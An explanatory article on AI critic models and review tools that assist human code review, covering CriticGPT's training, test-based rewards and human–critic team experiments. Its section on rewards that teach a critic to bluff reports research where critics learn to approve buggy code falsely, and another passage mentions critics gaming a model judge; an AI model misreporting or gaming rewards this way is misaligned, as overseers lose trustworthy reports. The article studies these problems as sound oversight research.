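# AI Critics and Code-Review Tools as Aids to Human Code Review

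## What code review does and why human reading time limits it

In code review, programmers read one another's changes to a program before those changes take effect. In the older form, which Michael Fagan set out in 1976, a group met in a room and went through the code line by line. Today's form is lighter. One or two colleagues read the change on a screen when they have time and leave comments.

Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now do part of this reading. A *critic* is a language model trained or prompted to describe the faults in a piece of work, here code. A *review tool* is a product that runs a critic on proposed changes and posts the results as comments. A person usually still decides whether the change goes in, so the comments are useful to the extent that they replace or improve that person's work.

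### From pull request to merge

A software project keeps its code in a shared repository, with a main version that everybody builds on. To change it, a programmer edits the code in a separate line of work, called a branch, and then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. According to *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request includes a description, a conversation, automated checks (tests, builds, security scans) and the *diff*, which shows the lines added, removed or altered. Reviewers read the diff and comment on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and somebody merges the change once it has passed the required reviews and checks.

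*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how code review works at Google, where every change to the main codebase is reviewed. The author previews the diff alongside the output of automatic code analysers, then mails it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment, the author uploads a new version, and this repeats until a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Across about nine million logged changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments, and the median time from start to finish was under four hours. These figures predate coding models, so they fairly represent review at the pace of human authors.

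### What reviewers are after

Programmers most often say they review code to find defects. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects first among their reasons for reviewing. Another 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. Smaller groups named finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping up with what the team is doing, and sharing ownership so that more than one person knows each part of the code.

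But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by hand, they found that only 14% concerned defects, about half the share that concerned code improvement. Most of the 78 defect comments were about small logical errors, such as a wrong condition, and six were about a high-level problem. Sadowski and colleagues found a similar pattern at Google. All 44 engineers who answered their survey called review valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had revealed a bug. An early employee told the researchers that Google had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand.

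Based on these numbers, human reviewers seem weak at finding bugs, which is what they most want from review. A bug-finding critic therefore has plenty of room to help, even though it addresses only a minority of what review does.

Review also checks whether a change solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system. This part of review seems to be growing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 71% said it had shifted toward these higher-level concerns. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI handled minor issues for them. Others seemed to shift out of necessity, because they no longer had time to read every line.

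Finally, an approval assigns responsibility. The Linux kernel project's rules for coding assistants forbid AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line with which a contributor certifies a submission, and they require the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Colleagues also share responsibility in a way that a tool does not. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability among colleagues as shared by the team, but they felt answerable mainly to their own professional standards when the feedback came from a language model.

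### Why reading is the slow part

All of these purposes require reviewers to understand the change. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding was the main challenge reviewers faced, and that difficulty with it usually caused the delays people complained about. One tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time." In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Respondents also said that finding defects requires the most understanding. This probably explains why so few comments are about defects, since reviewers can comment on formatting with only a shallow understanding of a change.

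The median Google developer reviewed about four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on review, or roughly forty minutes a change. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another and the two figures come from different periods. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid experienced contractors to write critiques of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors spent a median of around fifty minutes on each snippet, even though most snippets were short.

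For a long time, human reading speed did not limit code review much. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) puts this down to the "happy accident" that experienced engineers reviewed code faster than junior engineers wrote it, so reviews did not pile up. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, now produce code faster than experienced engineers can review it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human reading speed has not increased to match. Anthropic has also predicted that if people cannot keep up with Claude's output, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated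 AI Research*).

AI-written code can also make each change harder to understand. Authors used to be able to explain their changes well, and Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers often walked over to talk to them. An author who has let an agent write the change may be able to explain little of it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify a change had become more common, while 26% said less common.

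The median respondent in that survey reported six to ten hours of reviewing a week. Google's figure of 2.6 hours came from software logs, while the newer one comes from people's own estimates at a different company, so the two don't show that the burden has tripled. Open-source developers had earlier estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week on review.

### Human feedback and scalable oversight

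Careful reading is also in short supply when training language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to make a raw language model into a useful assistant. People rate or rank several of the model's answers to the same question. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The method relies on people finding it easier to judge an answer than to write one. But if a rater misses a bug, the faulty code gets a good rating, and training pushes the assistant toward writing more code like it. McAleese and colleagues treat the limits of human judgement as a fundamental limit on RLHF, and they built CriticGPT to help the raters.

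*Scalable oversight* is the wider research effort to help people judge work that they cannot fully check alone. Researchers define it in slightly different ways. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2016 definition about making effective use of limited human oversight, and one from 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more abstractly as designing protocols by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. The 2016 definition concerns limited attention, while the later two concern limited ability. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both problems, stating that supervision breaks down when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

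Code review is a good practical test of these ideas. McAleese and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Code reviewers do a real job under time pressure, and their mistakes have consequences. Researchers can also partly check the reviewers' answers, either by planting a bug and seeing who finds it or by running the program to see whether it fails.

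However, code review tests how people cope with limited attention more than how they cope with difficult work. Given a free afternoon, a competent engineer could probably work out what most pull requests do. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. If they are right, code review tests the more urgent problem. But if a tool helps busy experts, we would still learn fairly little from it about how people might supervise work that no expert could follow.

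### A path check with two bugs

An example from the CriticGPT paper makes the vocabulary concrete. The task was to write a function that opens a file for a user, but only if the file lies inside a directory called `/safedir`. Shortened and lightly rewritten, ChatGPT's answer worked like this:

```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside the safe directory")
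    return open(full)
```

The function converts the path to an absolute one and checks that it begins with `/safedir`. It looks fine and passes the obvious tests, but it will open files in any neighbouring directory whose name starts the same way, such as `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`. It will also follow a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, from inside `/safedir` to anywhere on the machine. Because `abspath` does not follow links, the function checks only the link's own path before `open` follows the link to its target.

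CriticGPT's comment identified both problems and recommended comparing the paths with a function called `commonpath`. The comment is a correct *finding*, which here means one claimed problem, whether it comes from a critic, a review tool or a person. But the suggested repair solves only one of the two problems by itself. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so it handles the neighbouring directory, but it doesn't handle links unless the programmer resolves them first. Even when a finding is correct, the reader may still have to think about the repair.

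Now imagine a weaker critic that reports three findings on the same function:

- Files in a directory such as `/safedir_private` pass the check. This is true and serious.
- A user can escape with a path such as `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. This is a *false alarm*, a finding that describes a problem the code does not have. `abspath` has already reduced that path to `/etc/passwd`, which the check rejects. The CriticGPT paper calls such a finding a hallucinated bug.
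- The directory name should be a named constant. This is a *nitpick*: true, arguably, but too minor to be worth the reader's time.

*Precision* is the share of reported findings that are correct, which here is two out of three because a nitpick still counts as correct. *Recall* is the share of real bugs that the critic reports. Here it is one out of two, since the critic missed the symbolic link.

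Precision doesn't measure whether a comment is worth reading, so a tool that posted only nitpicks could score 100% and still waste reviewers' time. Nobody knows how many bugs a real pull request contains, so researchers can calculate recall only against bugs that someone planted or has already found. Improving one measure also tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain false alarms and nitpicks.

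### Three ways to multiply review

People who hope that AI will multiply human review may want reviewers to catch more bugs per change, spend less time per change, or handle more changes per week. The last is closest to *review capacity*, the number of changes a group of people can review properly in a given time. The *multiplier* is review capacity with the tool divided by review capacity without it, at equal review quality.

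The condition about quality matters because a critic can change both how long a review takes and how many bugs it catches. If a reviewer spends forty minutes on a change and another five reading and checking a critic's findings, they may well catch more bugs, but they will review about 11% fewer changes in the same working week. If the reviewer instead trusts the critic, skims the diff and finishes in ten minutes, capacity appears to quadruple. But if bugs that the reviewer would once have caught now slip through, the true multiplier is lower, and counting approved changes will not reveal this.

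Even when a tool really saves time, the part of review it doesn't speed up limits the gain. If understanding the change takes 60% of a review and a tool removes all the other work, the review still takes 60% of its original time, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times. To go far beyond that, a tool would have to speed up understanding itself. When Newman and colleagues asked developers about their use of AI in review, 79% said it helped them understand a pull request or guided their reading. Time saved on one change also may not lead to more changes per week, because the reviewer may still be waiting for the author to reply or may spend the extra time on their own code.

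In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers thought AI had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests, and developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. These results are self-reported, and they do not show that the tools made matters worse. One interviewee had built a review agent because requests were coming in so fast. If people with the longest queues are the first to adopt a tool, we cannot tell from the survey how long those queues would have been without it.

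## How a critic model is trained to find bugs

Any capable language model will review code when asked. Developers train a critic to change which problems it reports and how often those problems are real. They need a way to score its critiques, which is harder than scoring code because nobody can run a critique to see whether it works. OpenAI's early critics learned from examples and later from human ratings. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly scored critics against test results or bugs that developers later fixed.

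### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI first tried the idea on ordinary text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. The models learned by imitating example critiques, a method called behavioural cloning. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people shown eight model-written critiques of each model-written summary found 50% more flaws than people without help. When a person had written a deliberately misleading summary, people spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

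This was a fairly easy test, since people could evaluate a summary well alone in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at predicting whether an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. This weakness matters more for code, because a reviewer who learns only that something is wrong with a change still has to find it.

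### Planting bugs and rating critiques

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The critic reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and attaches a comment to each quotation. As the first step in training, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

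In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT writes a function that returns a list of `n` separate empty lists. The contractor changes the body to `[[]] * n`. The result looks identical when printed, but it contains the same inner list `n` times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor then describes the bug as though they had found it in code review.

Next, the contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught the bug in all three, the contractor tried a trickier one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI also updated the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection, so later bugs had to get past a better critic.

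The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or false alarm, and its overall quality. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

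OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall ratings and then optimised the critic against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the critic in small steps. The critic and ChatGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, but OpenAI used less compute to fine-tune the critic than to fine-tune ChatGPT. The dataset was also small, as the paper's token counts imply roughly 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 without.

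### What planted bugs add and distort

Many ordinary ChatGPT answers contain no serious bug, so a critic would have had little to find if OpenAI had skipped planting bugs and asked people to rate critiques of those answers. Raters who don't know what is wrong with the code may also fail to notice when every critique has missed the problem, or may struggle to check an obscure claim. Once they know of one real bug, they can at least agree on which critiques caught it.

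McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing two critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more when the rating form described a planted bug. The reward model learns from these ratings, so inconsistent ratings make it worse, which in turn makes the critic worse. In automated tests, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both natural and planted bugs.

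The drawback is that the critic gets best at finding the kinds of bugs that people plant. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

Planted bugs can also make a critic look better or worse than it is, and how people plant a bug seems to matter more than whether it was planted. OpenAI's planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs it used for comparison, partly because a rater had already caught all of the natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports the opposite for code that describes computer hardware. Across twelve models, reviewers missed the bug in 28 of 504 cases when a language model had made the mistake, but in 9 of 504 when the researchers had made a small mechanical change, such as swapping an operator.

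McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant bugs that resemble the mistakes models make. Researchers who train models to repair code have since tried this. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both plants bugs and fixes them. When given only simple instructions to plant a bug, it made superficial one-line changes. *BugPilot* (2025) instead had coding agents do realistic development work, such as adding a feature, and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. A model trained on these bugs did 2% better, with half as many training examples, than one trained on deliberately planted bugs. These experiments trained models to fix bugs, so they are only indirect evidence about critics, but critics also need realistic mistakes to train on.

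### Searching for a better critique

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT precise but too cautious. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. McAleese and colleagues recovered the missing findings with Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that runs each time the critic reviews code and leaves the critic itself unchanged.

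Every comment in a critique begins with a quotation from the code, called a highlight. By adding the marker that opens a quotation, the procedure forces the critic to pick another piece of code to comment on, even where it would have stopped. In the first round the critic writes four critiques, and the reward model picks the best two. The critic then extends each of these in four different ways, which gives eight longer critiques, and the reward model again picks two. After three of these later rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure returns the one with the highest value of

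`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score for the critique, `num_highlights` is the number of highlights in the critique, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a number set by the researchers. The reward model has learned to give lower scores to nitpicks and false alarms, so padding a critique usually lowers `rm_score`. The modifier sets how large a drop in `rm_score` is acceptable for each additional highlight.

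Take the path check from the previous section, which lets users open files in neighbouring directories and follow symbolic links out of the safe one. Suppose the search has produced three critiques, with these invented scores:

| Critique | Highlights | `rm_score` | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: neighbouring directory only | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.6 |
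| B: neighbouring directory and symbolic link | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | **2.4** | 3.0 |
| C: both bugs, a false alarm and a nitpick | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

With the modifier at 0, A wins and the reader doesn't learn about the symbolic link. At 0.3, B wins and the reader sees both bugs and nothing else. At 0.6, C wins and the reader sees the same two bugs plus two useless comments. B overtakes A once the modifier passes 0.2, and C overtakes B once it passes 0.45.

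McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for most of their results. They did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### How CriticGPT did on its own

Contractors who did not know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in more than 80% on planted bugs. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports this second 63% figure.

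The human critics were typical of the contractors OpenAI used, and McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely do better. Without help, contractors made fewer comments, and some did not know the Python libraries involved. Their critiques did contain far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's. (Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed some of its false alarms.)

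The researchers compared CriticGPT, without the search, to ordinary ChatGPT models of several sizes to estimate how much the training had added. They extrapolated that matching its performance by scale alone would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. They called this estimate naive. It also rests on planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, so the advantage on natural bugs was probably smaller.

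OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time.

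The two groups aren't quite comparable because the critic picked out the answers in the first group but not those in the second. Part of the difference may come from the critic selecting worse answers, and part from people noticing more with its help. Either would be useful, but in the other 76% of cases, someone read a critique and did not confirm a serious problem.

McAleese and colleagues also revisited the 2022 finding that models could detect flaws they did not describe, by training separate models to predict only whether code contained a planted bug. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no judgement is therefore a poor estimate of the most a critic could find.

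All of this work used short code. OpenAI chose answers that were at least half Python and kept only the largest block of code in each. Answers with a planted bug averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The critic could not look at other files or explore a repository, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. They also did not test whether training ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would improve the code it wrote. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later methods but was not suitable for deployment.

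### Using test results as the reward

Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters miss bugs. Running the code is an alternative. In the simplest version of this training, the critic gives a verdict on a program and earns a reward if the verdict is right. *Critique-Coder* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) used this kind of reward to train a critic that reads the full record of a coding agent's work and judges whether the agent succeeded. The starting model approved nearly everything and caught only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. Hu and Chong first trained it to imitate explanations from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. The final critic caught 64% of the failures, and overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

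About 66% of the runs in the test set had succeeded, so a critic that approved everything would have been 66% accurate, the same as the critic after imitation alone. On one of the three sources of test data, the final critic was 62% accurate, below the 68% it would have reached by approving everything.

A correct verdict also doesn't tell a reviewer where the bug is. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a critic for the results of its advice. The critic reads a programming problem and an attempted solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. Another model, which the researchers leave unchanged, revises the solution using the critique. The critic earns 1 if the revised code passes every test and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge the critique itself.

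Most critiques of attempts at a hard problem do not lead to a correct solution, so an untrained critic rarely receives a reward. Xie and colleagues therefore first showed a model the test results and had it write critiques based on them. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the results.

PPO, the first method tried for the reinforcement learning stage, was unstable. It relies on an extra network to estimate how good the critic's output is, and those estimates were noisy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no such network, replaced it. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, and each is scored against the group's average result. If all of them succeed or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that solution.

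On a set of hard competition problems, the second model solved 7.88% without any critique. Critiques changed this as follows:

| Critic | Wrong solutions repaired (% of problems) | Right solutions broken (% of problems) | Solved after one revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After imitation | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

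Training the critic by imitation helped the second model repair more solutions, but also led it to break more good ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning led to more repairs and fewer broken solutions. After five rounds of critique and revision, the second model solved 16.24% of the problems. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than itself, improve from 20.61% to 23.03%.

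This reward measures whether a critique helps another model, and the same critique may not help a person. Code revised with the trained critic's advice resembled the original less than code revised after self-critique. On a different benchmark, code revised with the critic's advice timed out more often than code written with no critique (16.6% against 10.5%). A suggestion to rewrite the whole function can earn full reward, but it would give a human reviewer more new code to read. A partly false critique can also earn full reward if the other model happens to fix the bug anyway.

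*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trained a critic alongside the model whose code it judged. The coding model writes eight attempts at each task, the critic predicts which will pass, and then the tests run. The critic's scores influence the coding model's training only to the extent that they rank the attempts in the same order as the tests. This raised the average score on six programming benchmarks by 3.4 points compared with the same kind of training without a critic. The method also avoids the problem of unnatural planted bugs, because the critic learns from mistakes the coding model is currently making.

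### Learning from bugs that developers fixed

Competition problems look little like pull requests, but public repositories contain years of bugs that people made in real projects, along with the changes that fixed them. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic trained on this record for Cognition, the company behind the code editor Windsurf. The training data link each fix to the change that introduced the bug.

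In one example from the open-source project goose, the program called a function while holding a lock that the function might also need. A lock stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once, so the program could wait forever for itself to release it. A later pull request fixed this, so the training data include it as a known bug in the earlier change.

During training, the critic works inside a copy of the repository and lists the bugs it finds in the change. The trainers match this list against the known bugs to get the critic's precision *P* and recall *R*. If there are no known bugs and the critic reports none, both count as 1. If it reports bugs in a change that has no known ones, both count as 0. The aim is to raise a standard combination of the two, averaged over many changes:

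F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A smaller β gives more weight to precision. The team started with β = 1 but switched to β = 0.5 after employees who tried the tool found that it flagged many harmless changes.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each review, but F<sub>β</sub> depends on averages over all reviews. Feng and colleagues approximated F<sub>β</sub> by a straight line near the critic's starting performance, which gave a reward of ½*P* + *R* for each review.

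The reward is meant to favour precision but gives recall twice the weight, because the weights come from the slopes of F<sub>β</sub>. The slope for precision divided by the slope for recall is *R*²/(β²*P*²). With β = 0.5, a ratio of one half implies that recall started at only about 35% of precision, so a small gain in recall raised F<sub>β</sub> more than an equal gain in precision. At the same starting point, β = 1 would have given precision one eighth of recall's weight, so the switch to 0.5 made precision count four times as much relative to recall.

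*Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), by Cognition's training partner Applied Compute, describes training a critic first for accuracy and then, more briefly, for speed. When the team rewarded both from the start, the critic tended to learn quick, shallow reviews that missed real bugs. The team based the penalty for slowness on how soon people moved on after starting a check, which about half did within five seconds.

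Reward design did not eliminate false alarms. Testers complained about some that the critic could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no efficient way to do this. The team added tools for finding definitions and references, then retrained the critic.

On held-out examples from the same dataset, the final critic matched Claude Opus 4.6, the only existing model that met Cognition's quality standard, and ran about ten times faster. It still scored lower than Opus 4.6 on bugs from Cognition's own code, which the team had kept out of the training data, but training narrowed the gap in F<sub>1</sub> score (F<sub>β</sub> with β = 1) from 0.49 to 0.29.

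The record of known bugs is also incomplete. If the critic finds a real bug that nobody fixed, the reward counts it as a false alarm. This may make the critic less likely to report bugs that developers tend to overlook, which are the ones a human reviewer most needs help finding.

### Rewards that teach a critic to bluff

Tests can show that code has a bug but not that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this affects a critic's training. The models read short Python functions, half of which had a bug. A model could either approve a function or call it buggy and supply an input that should make it fail. A program then ran the function on that input, and the model earned *r* if the function failed and nothing if it didn't. The model earned *b* for approving any function, because nobody checked approvals.

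Suppose the function is buggy and the model's inputs expose such bugs with probability *p*. Reporting the bug earns *pr* on average, while approving the function always earns *b*. The model therefore earns more by wrongly approving the function whenever *pr* is less than *b*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so if *r* and *b* had been equal, it would have earned more by approving buggy code. For honest reports to earn more, *r* had to be more than about 1.36 times *b*.

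The experiments largely fit this calculation. Across code and two other kinds of task, no run with a starting ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Runs that started below 1 did end that way unless the model's evidence improved quickly enough during training. But rewarding bug reports too heavily made the two code models call correct functions buggy more often. At a ratio of 2, they approved correct functions about as often as before training. At 3, they approved only 45% and 52% of them.

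Scoring the critic's evidence on good code as well as bad can reduce both problems. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write a test for a reported issue and rewards the model based on whether correct patches pass the test and incorrect ones fail. A test that rejects every patch therefore has no advantage over one that accepts every patch.

### When the tests are not enough

Tests can be a questionable standard. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured critics that were given instructions but not trained as critics. They read Python functions written by another model, and the faulty functions had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One critic read each function eight times and blocked 30.0% of the faulty functions at least once, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. When Dong added a sentence telling the critic to look for what the visible tests did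 not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty functions in a single reading, up from 10. Flags on correct code appeared to rise too, so a critic's recall is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

Dong then looked at 57 faulty functions that no critic from the first three model families had flagged. Two models classified these functions, and both labelled the same 44 as cases where the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. If these 44 had been used as training data, the reward would have penalised a critic for failing to guess an unwritten requirement.

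Most comments in human code review concern something other than defects, and tests cannot score those comments. *Sphinx* (2026) instead bases the critic's reward on a checklist, specific to each pull request, of points that a good review should cover. The researchers chose this over asking a language model for an overall opinion of each review, because a critic can learn to get high scores from such a judge without reviewing well. They also reduce the reward for long reviews to discourage padding.

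## What people catch when a critic helps them

To measure how much a critic helps reviewers, researchers compare people who review alone with *human–critic teams*, in which one person reviews code with a critic's findings in front of them and decides which to keep. The critic's test scores don't measure this help, because the reviewer still has to read and judge its findings. Teams usually write fuller reviews than people alone, but they tend to catch about as much as their critic does. The laboratory experiments that timed reviewers found no time saved.

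### The CriticGPT team experiment

McAleese and colleagues ran their team experiment with contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. A contractor working alone wrote a critique from scratch, typically in about fifty minutes. An assisted contractor started from a form containing CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Assisted contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

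Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. They saw a description of a known bug in the code and judged a critique comprehensive if it included every clear and severe problem. By this measure, teams did substantially better than people alone, on both planted and natural bugs, but no better than CriticGPT alone. Teams reported fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, but more than people alone.

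The paper plots these rates in a bar chart without giving their values, but it does report how often raters preferred one critique to another on natural bugs. They preferred the team's critique to the unaided person's in 60.4% of comparisons, slightly below CriticGPT's 63%. The paper's 69% confidence interval for the team is 58.0% to 62.8%. A conventional 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 56% to 65%. That range is entirely above 50%, so raters did prefer the team's critiques, but it includes 63%, so the team's figure is too close to CriticGPT's to tell which is higher.

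OpenAI wrote in its announcement of this result that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time." The figure is the preference rate, so it does not mean that assisted people caught 60% more bugs. McAleese and colleagues warn that such preferences depend partly on style and may overstate how well a model does.

The paper gives no time for assisted contractors, even in its appendix, so we can't tell whether starting from CriticGPT's critique shortened or lengthened the fifty minutes. McAleese and colleagues list longer studies of contractors' productivity as future work. Whether assisted ratings lead to better models also remains untested. One reason the ratings might not, according to McAleese and colleagues, is that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, and training on consistently biased ratings could make the model worse.

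One smaller experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a model's critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem but sampled only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT more thorough.

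### The person as a filter

CriticGPT's search procedure can be adjusted to produce more comprehensive critiques, but these also contain more false alarms and nitpicks. At the same level of comprehensiveness, teams of a human and CriticGPT made fewer of these spurious claims than CriticGPT alone, across all the settings the researchers tried.

People can achieve this mainly by deleting findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic reviews a batch of code at a long setting and at a short one, and that a person then edits the long critiques:

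| Source of the findings | Findings | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, short setting | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Critic, long setting | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Person editing the long critiques | 260 | 220 | 85% |

The person has deleted 120 of the 160 false alarms and, by mistake, 20 of the 240 correct findings. The edited list has more correct findings and higher precision than the short critiques. The critic could not achieve this by writing less, because it would have to rely on its own judgement about what to leave out. A person can run the code, or look up how a library behaves, and find that a confident claim is false.

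More generally, let *P* be the critic's precision, and suppose the person keeps a share *k* of its correct findings and a share *f* of its false alarms. The precision of the edited list is then

*P*′ = *kP* / (*kP* + *f*(1 − *P*))

This is higher than *P* whenever *k* is greater than *f*. Recall becomes *k* times the critic's recall, plus any bugs the person adds that the critic missed. So a person who only deletes the critic's claims can't catch more bugs than the critic, however skilled they are. This fits the CriticGPT result, where teams made fewer spurious claims than the critic but were no more comprehensive.

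How much the filter helps depends on how well people can tell a correct finding from a false one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested a similar skill in 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true at that point in the program. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, about the same as chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

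If reviewers filtered a critic's findings this badly, *k* would be 0.74 and *f* would be 0.51. They would again keep about 260 findings from the long critiques in the table, but only 178 would be correct. Precision would rise from 60% to 68%, still below what the critic achieves alone at the short setting, and the reviewers would discard 62 correct findings. Judging a bug report is somewhat different from judging an assertion, because a bug report usually gives a reason that the reader can check. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that reviewers will remove most of a critic's mistakes.

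People also seem to get worse at rejecting bad suggestions as the code gets harder. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The experiment did not establish that labeling the revision as human or AI made a difference. The problem may therefore be a tendency to defer to any available suggestion when the code is difficult, more than deference to AI in particular.

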